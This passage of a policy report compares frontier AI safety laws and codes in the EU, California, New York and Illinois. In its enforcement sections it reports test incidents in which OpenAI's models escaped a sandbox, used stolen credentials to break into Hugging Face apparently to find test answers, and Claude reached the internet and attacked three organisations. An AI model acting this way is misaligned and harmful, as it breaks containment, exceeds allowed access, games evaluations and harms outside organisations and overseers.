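The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some companies now made a pause depend on what competitors did, which revives the antitrust problem of a joint pause. The pledges resembled the strongest promise made at Seoul, and the companies retreated from them as their models were becoming more dangerous.

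*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the institute has long favoured aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open models like its own, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. These are reasons to treat the grades with caution, but they don't affect the finding on pauses, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

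### Anthropic's proposal to lawmakers

In July 2025 Anthropic published a text with the same purpose as an ABA model code. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) offers the text for use "at the federal, state, or international level".

The proposal covered only the largest developers. Anthropic suggested, as examples, a threshold of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Each developer would have to write and publish a safety framework, certify that it was complying, and publish a summary of its tests whenever it released a model. The framework would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harm from models acting on their own against their developers' intentions. Anthropic specifically proposed making it illegal to lie about compliance, which would also trigger existing whistleblower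 protections.

Anthropic opposed more detailed rules because methods for testing models become outdated within months. It also pointed out that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar frameworks, and argued that a law would stop companies from withdrawing them later. The proposal comes close to what Schwartz and Scott's theory predicts, because a leading member of the industry drafted rules that the leading members already satisfied. It would still have had some value as a minimum standard, but a company could have weakened its pause pledge as long as it published the new version and told the truth about following it.

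A year later Anthropic (2026) asked for considerably more in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Developers would have to hire an independent evaluator, who could publish criticisms of them. They would face fines that rose with their global revenue. Anthropic also wanted a way to block or deter the release of very dangerous models, and gave lawmakers several options without choosing between them. It wrote mainly for the US federal government but encouraged states and other countries to adapt the text.

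Anthropic, a private drafter, took its recommended definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53, as the ABA had once borrowed from a state bar's code.

### How the EU gave a code legal effect

European lawmakers reversed the ABA's order, passing the law first and leaving the detailed text for later. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models, those that pose "systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk, but the Act gives little detail on how. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply that detail.

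Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, according to Hello Partner's *Meta Refuses to Sign EU AI Code of Practice in Shocking Statement*. The process was open to companies and other interested groups. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the code on July 10, 2025. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

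The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This was a weaker step than a state's adoption of the Model Rules, because the EU code remains voluntary even after this approval. The Act binds developers whether or not they sign the code.

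A developer that signs the code can rely on it to show that it is meeting its duties. One that does not sign must show this by other adequate means. The Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, which gives them "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden", according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. Signatories can opt out of a chapter, but they then lose these benefits for the duties it covers, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

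A company that signs the Code of Practice can still be found in breach of the EU AI Act. The Act formally presumes compliance only for companies that follow official European standards, which are due in August 2027 at the earliest. The code serves as a substitute until then.

### What the safety chapter demands

A signatory has to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must then identify the systemic risks from each advanced model, test for them, and decide whether they are acceptable. Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. If the company finds the risks unacceptable, it may not proceed with the model until it has reduced them.

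The company also sends the AI Office a report on each model. Part of the report describes how the company intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, how to rank them when they conflict, and the topics on which it should refuse instructions. The company must also include the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model before a user types anything.

Signatories must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the records for at least five years. They must also look for incidents themselves, for instance in news coverage and research papers, and give users and other developers a way to report them.

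A regulator can easily check whether a report arrived within 15 days, but would find it much harder to check whether a company was right to call a risk acceptable, partly because each company proposes and justifies its own criteria in its framework. So although the chapter includes the promise to stop, which is the clause developers have been most reluctant to keep, it gives them a large say in when that clause applies.

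### Who signed and who refused

The Commission announced 26 signatories on August 1, 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 its list had shrunk to 21, but still included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. OpenAI also asked California to accept the code as a way of complying with state rules. The more than 180 signatories mentioned in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content.

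xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

Meta refused to sign any part of the EU Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on July 18, 2025, and said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*.

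If Kaplan was right about the scope, the signatories had volunteered for duties that the Act does not impose, and Meta could comply with the Act by doing less. But refusing the code did not exempt Meta from the Act. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta, like several signatories, published a fuller safety framework as legal deadlines in the EU and the United States approached.

### Whether companies wrote their own rules

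Critics of a code like this can object that the companies it regulates had too much influence over it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, came close to saying so while urging companies to sign. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes her as saying that the code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry and thought Microsoft would probably sign. The leading developers also already had the kind of safety framework that is at the centre of the code.

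Arguably, nobody could have written a workable text without the developers, because much of what they know about training and testing their models is not public. The AI Office could hardly have supplied that knowledge, since its evaluation unit still had only 36 staff a year after the code appeared, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Independent experts wrote the final text, whereas lawyers wrote and approved the ABA's rules for their own profession. Meta's refusal to sign also suggests that the drafters did not simply give the industry what it wanted, although the text may still have suited most other companies.

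Schwartz and Scott advise private drafters to keep to technical subjects. Developers' knowledge is a good reason to give them a large part in writing the rules on testing and incident reports, but the code also lets each company make the first judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which is not only a technical question. This matters more if the Commission enforces the Act mainly by checking whether signatories follow the code, because a weak clause in the code then weakens the law too. The AI Office can challenge a company's judgement that a risk is acceptable only if it has enough staff who understand the evidence.

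### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers began to apply on August 2, 2025, but for the first year the European Commission could not investigate companies, order them to change anything or fine them, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission received information from developers and held what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Most of the relevant companies were using the code by then.

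The Commission gained its full powers on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also require a company to take a model off the market, according to Gao's article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

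On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers that the office expects developers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. This is an informed reading, since Mätzler's law firm represents AI providers in the EU. If it is correct, the code has become the standard even for Meta, which did not sign it.

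The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers well. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The first serious test involves two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the attacks had affected any EU-based organisations.

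By December 6 the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Publicly, the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The outcome of the investigations may depend on an exemption in the Act for research. Both incidents happened during tests, before any release to customers. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. If it does not, the Commission cannot fine a signatory under the code instead, because its power to fine comes entirely from the Act.

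## 2024 to 2025: California writes its own frontier AI law

California's legislature passed its first safety bill for frontier AI in August 2024, the month the EU's AI Act came into force. The governor vetoed the bill, and the law enacted a year later leaves far more of the detail to AI companies.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the first bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models to make sure they did not harm people, as Myrow reported in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* (2024). Before training a model, they would also have had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. The bill would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable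 risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

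In May 2024, sixteen companies had promised at Seoul to hold back models whose risks they could not reduce enough, but each company decided for itself how much risk was too much. Under SB 1047, a court could have found that a company had accepted too much risk.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic concluded, after winning some amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, calls unusual. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a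 model for something risky.

The complaint about size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year later. SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The duties changed much more than the scope did, so the earlier bill's duties were probably the real obstacle.

### The governor's experts

Newsom wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. To get them, he turned to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Cuéllar was on the California Supreme Court when it approved the state's new rules for lawyers in 2018, and he has since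 joined Anthropic.

Their working group released a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on June 17. The group took no position on any bill. It offered eight principles and summed up its approach as "trust but verify," meaning that companies publish their safety practices and others have the means to check them. It wanted protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, a system for reporting harm after a model's release, and thresholds that officials could revise. The group concluded from the history of consumer products and energy that policy should use an industry's expertise but verify its claims independently.

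Like the Kutak Commission, which drafted the Model Rules, the California group had experts do the work before any lawmaker voted. But a court could adopt the commission's rules by order, while the California group wrote principles that someone still had to turn into clauses.

Wiener did so in SB 53, a bill introduced that January. On July 9 he drew on the report to expand it into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis for members, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In Sacramento, a bill's source is an outside group that brings it to a legislator and often helps write it. Private groups therefore probably helped write SB 53, though they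 did so through one senator's bill and not a published code of their own.

### OpenAI's alternative

While the bill was before the Assembly, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on August 11. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant once it signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have been a broad equivalence clause, a provision that treats compliance with a named outside standard as compliance with the state's own rule. OpenAI stood to qualify both ways, because it had announced that it would sign the EU code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models.

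Lehane argued that the EU code already contained many of the duties California was considering. He also argued that federal testers could do work that a state could not, such as tests that require sensitive information and national security expertise. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that the 1,000 or so AI bills then before state legislatures could create a patchwork of laws that Chinese companies would probably ignore.

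The point about federal testers is a good one, and the duplication was real. But Lehane asked for credit for signing, and a company can sign a code and then break it. California could not have penalised the breach, and neither could the European Commission until August 2026. For the first seven months of SB 53, a signature would have exempted OpenAI from the only regulator with the power to fine it. A testing agreement with CAISI would also have been a poor substitute, because testing a model does not protect an employee who reports a danger. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, whereas SB 53 was meant to make them public.

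The legislature did not give the EU code any such status. It included a much narrower equivalence clause, which covers only incident reporting and only federal texts. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal text instead, and it breaks California law if it fails to meet that standard. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard weakens. Legislators could have written a similar clause for a private code, with the same safeguards, but the office cannot designate one under the law they passed.

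Other late changes favoured the industry. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts had let the attorney general update the law's definitions by regulation, but the final version does not. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the bill. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on September 8, three days after the last major amendments. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Governor Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it on September 29.

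### What SB 53 requires

The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 compute threshold and affiliates' revenue towards the $500 million. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run it intends to take past the compute threshold.

Every frontier developer has to publish basic facts about its new models, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the statute's fines for violating these duties apply only to large frontier developers.

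A large frontier developer must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes its approach to each of ten subjects listed in the statute. The table shows what the statute specifies and what it leaves to the company for some of these subjects.

| Subject | What the state requires | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | An account of the thresholds it uses to identify them | Where to set the thresholds and how to test for them |
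| Safeguards | An account of how it applies them | Which safeguards are enough |
| Release and extensive internal use | An account of how it reviews the risks first | How much risk to accept |
| Outside evaluators | An account of how it uses them | Whom to invite and what to show them |
| Changes to the framework | The new text and a justification, within 30 days of a material change | Whether to strengthen or weaken it |

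When a state adopts the Model Rules, every lawyer there has the same duty to keep clients' money separate from their own. SB 53 instead requires each developer to write down how it will handle catastrophic risk and to follow what it wrote, so each company has its own code. Each company must review its framework at least once a year. It may weaken the framework at any time if it publishes the change and a reason, and the statute sets no standard for judging the reason.

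The state's disclosure rules are more specific. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report listing the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

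A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and a theft of model weights or a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit it. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year.

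SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who warn the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Once an employee shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. "Illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53, though an engineer on another team who reports a danger that breaks no law has weaker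 protection.

A large developer that misses a required publication or report, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to recover it. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company subject to it, while the EU's maximum penalty is at least 3 per cent.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider federal and international thresholds and consult academics, companies and open-source developers. The definitions change only if the legislature passes a bill. State courts can amend their rules for lawyers by order, but amendments to the Model Rules have still taken years to spread.

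### The clause on outside standards

The first subject the framework must cover is how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The statute does not define these terms, list any approved standards or appoint anyone to decide when the industry has reached consensus. It requires only a description, so a company could arguably comply by writing that it had considered the available standards and found none that suited its models.

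California had little to incorporate in 2025. The EU's official standards were still two years away, and Bommasani and colleagues had found that summer that the industry had not settled on transparency norms. In the statute's opening findings, legislators called published safety frameworks "an industry best practice" but said that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how little the clause can require. OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" standards that include ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. OpenAI also credits METR's original proposal for company safety policies. The two standards suit almost any organisation that develops or uses AI, and neither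 specifies how much help with a biological weapon a model must be able to give before its developer should withhold the model. It would also be hard to prove that OpenAI had not been "informed by" these standards.

If a large developer committed in its framework to following a named private code, a breach of the code would also be a breach of state law, because the developer must comply with its framework. The attorney general could then seek a penalty. No court, legislature or agency would have to adopt the code first, as one must with an ABA text.

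This would be a weak kind of adoption, since a developer could drop the code by publishing a revised framework, and a rival that had never named the code would have no duty to follow it. The standards clause might put some pressure on the rival, though the statute would not require it to adopt the code. If most large developers followed the same code, that code would be the obvious evidence of "industry-consensus best practices", and a company that rejected it would find it awkward to describe its approach to such practices without mentioning the code.

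A code of this kind would mainly specify what the legislature did not: which tests to run, what results should stop a release, and what access to give evaluators. Developers would presumably agree most easily on tests they already run. The most important gap in the law is what results should stop a release, and a code that depends on industry consensus is least likely to fill that gap well.

### The first year

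SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which may go beyond the law. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 and also kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond what the law requires.

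The separation matters legally because the attorney general can penalise a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, while a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy is harder to enforce. The ban on misleading statements may still apply to a company that lies about following its voluntary policy. Even so, companies have a reason to keep their most ambitious promises out of the legal document. OpenAI also wrote its document to cover both SB 53 and the EU code, which gave it some of the harmonisation it had asked Newsom for.

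The first public accusation came within six weeks, in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and saw no sign of them.

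OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it relied on proxies because it had no definitive test for such independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

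OpenAI had written the disputed sentence and clarified its meaning in a report released with the model. Lawyers who dispute the meaning of a Model Rule can consult official comments, ethics opinions and past decisions, none of them written by the lawyer under investigation. A shared AI code with published opinions would give the attorney general similar sources to rely on.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and had confined them to a closed environment. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that fetched software from outside. They then moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access and used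 stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below the catastrophic level. KQED also points to the law's exception for safety tests. Whether that exception applies is debatable, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception and OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking. But according to Pho, the state also considered the incident below the reporting threshold. SB 1047 would probably have covered it, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Wiener now thinks Newsom should have signed that bill.

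On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models still in training or testing for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise confidential information. If California had accepted Lehane's proposal a year earlier, OpenAI's signature on the EU code could have counted as compliance with this duty too.

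Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and soon afterwards subpoenaed it for details of its models' security. Bonta said developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks by their models, but Duball does not report that the investigation rests on SB 53. By early December the attorney general had apparently not sued anyone under that law.

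*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, but argues that the state needs fuller reports of serious incidents and more capacity to evaluate models. So far the law relies more on trusting companies than on checking their claims. It makes companies describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require an audit, and the Office of Emergency Services can review incident reports only if someone sends them. The paper also notes that California must decide how detailed safety frameworks should be as it implements the law. A private code could supply a template.

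Some California politicians now want the state itself to write more of the substance of the rules. On December 7, 2026, lawmakers introduced bills for new safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Bonta has joined a state senator in proposing "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down.

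## 2025 to 2026: New York and Illinois adopt versions of California's text

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025, three months before Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53. The bill was stricter than SB 53, but by March 2026 New York had replaced it with a text taken largely from the California law. Illinois enacted its own version in July 2026. Although California wrote SB 53 as an ordinary statute for its own use, legislators in the other two states used it much as state courts have used the Model Rules, as a draft to copy, alter and adopt.

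### How New York's bill changed

State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. As introduced in March 2025, the bill had much in common with SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. Large developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and let employees warn the attorney general of danger. They could not have released a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 deaths from a biological weapon.

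The Senate passed an amended bill on June 12 (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). The bill no longer included the audits or the whistleblower protections, but it still banned unreasonably risky releases.

In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it soon afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act this way on December 19, 2025, writing, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill," in a memo reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The promised amendment passed its second chamber on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed and replaced the whole article of law that the June bill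 had created.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 5 per cent of the cost of training computing | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 15 per cent of that cost | $30 million | $3 million |

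Hochul did not publicly explain why she wanted California's approach. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, think that approach probably seemed less likely to provoke the industry. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that technology companies had pressed for changes while the sponsors wanted stronger rules. SB 53 was a convenient compromise because another governor had already signed it, Anthropic had endorsed it, and nobody in Albany had to negotiate a text from scratch.

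### What New York copied and what it added

Much of the copying was word for word. The amended act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, its thresholds for computing power and revenue, and its list of ten subjects for a safety framework. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that most of the opening findings are also the same. New York's legislators list wildfire forecasting among the benefits they expect from AI, an example that probably came from California's text.

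The clause on frameworks differs by one verb. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe how it "handles" each one. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thinks the change may have no practical effect, although "handles" might modestly suggest that New York expects working procedures and not just a general outlook.

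New York's main addition is a new office in its Department of Financial Services. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office. A privately held company must name every owner of 5 per cent or more. Developers share the cost of running the office, just as Arkansas lawyers pay for their own disciplinary system, and a company that fails to file can be charged $1,000 a day. The filing requirement is a little like licensing, except that the act gives the office no power to turn a developer away, whereas a state supreme court can refuse to admit a lawyer.

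The office can also make rules, and may consider new reporting duties if they would improve safety and transparency. California's legislature has to pass a bill to do the same. On this point, New York's approach is closer to how state courts regulate lawyers.

New York also copied a gap in SB 53. New York's final law defines a critical safety incident the same way California's does, so it would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models either. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 probably would have, because it counted any critical failure of a developer's controls that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt.

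Commentators disagree about whether New York requires audits. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists them among the act's duties, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* says that neither New York nor California requires them. The amended act supports Davis Wright Tremaine's reading. It requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and to publish how much outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

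The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 had no audit clause. They had dropped the audits before the vote, so Hochul's negotiations cannot have been the reason they were removed. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, instead recounts that New York passed an audit requirement and then removed it after months of negotiation.

### Illinois adds an audit

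On February 3, 2026, state senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which copied California's text almost unchanged. Its clause on federal standards still mistakenly referred to incident reporting "to the State of California". A House bill, listed as the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act*, borrowed the official title of California's SB 53 as well.

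The legislature eventually acted through SB 315, which had been pending in the Senate since January 2025. Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments on May 11, 2026. The Senate passed the amended bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

As enacted, Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, keeps California's definitions and its ten subjects. It also requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, though the developer can require them to stay on its premises and restrict note-taking.

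The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's main section, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

New York's legislators had given up a very similar clause a year earlier. Both clauses require a developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", and both require a detailed assessment of internal controls. Illinois combined the law California enacted with a clause New York had discarded. The ABA's delegates similarly struck out the Kutak Commission's proposal on client fraud in 1983 and largely restored it twenty years later.

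The audit improves on California's law. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, it had to rely on what the company had published, whereas an auditor could have read the internal records. The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to check whether a developer follows its framework.

An Illinois auditor mostly checks whether a developer has complied with its own document. A developer could therefore set its danger thresholds far too high, follow them and get a clean report. The law also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which somebody will have to work out for frontier AI.

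### The three laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same, but only for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research at universities | Same as California |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
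| If there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audits | None | None | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | No provision | Protects the same staff as California |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones |
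| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks start in 2028 |

New York's AI law has no whistleblower protections, but this may matter less than it seems. Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest legislators left them out because the state's general whistleblower law may already apply. Illinois requires an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates, as California's SB 53 already did, although Davis Wright Tremaine credits Illinois with going beyond California on both.

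New York and Illinois changed deadlines, penalties and audit requirements, but they barely changed the duty to describe how a company manages catastrophic risk. Most states had also made few changes to the ABA's vague duty to give candid advice.

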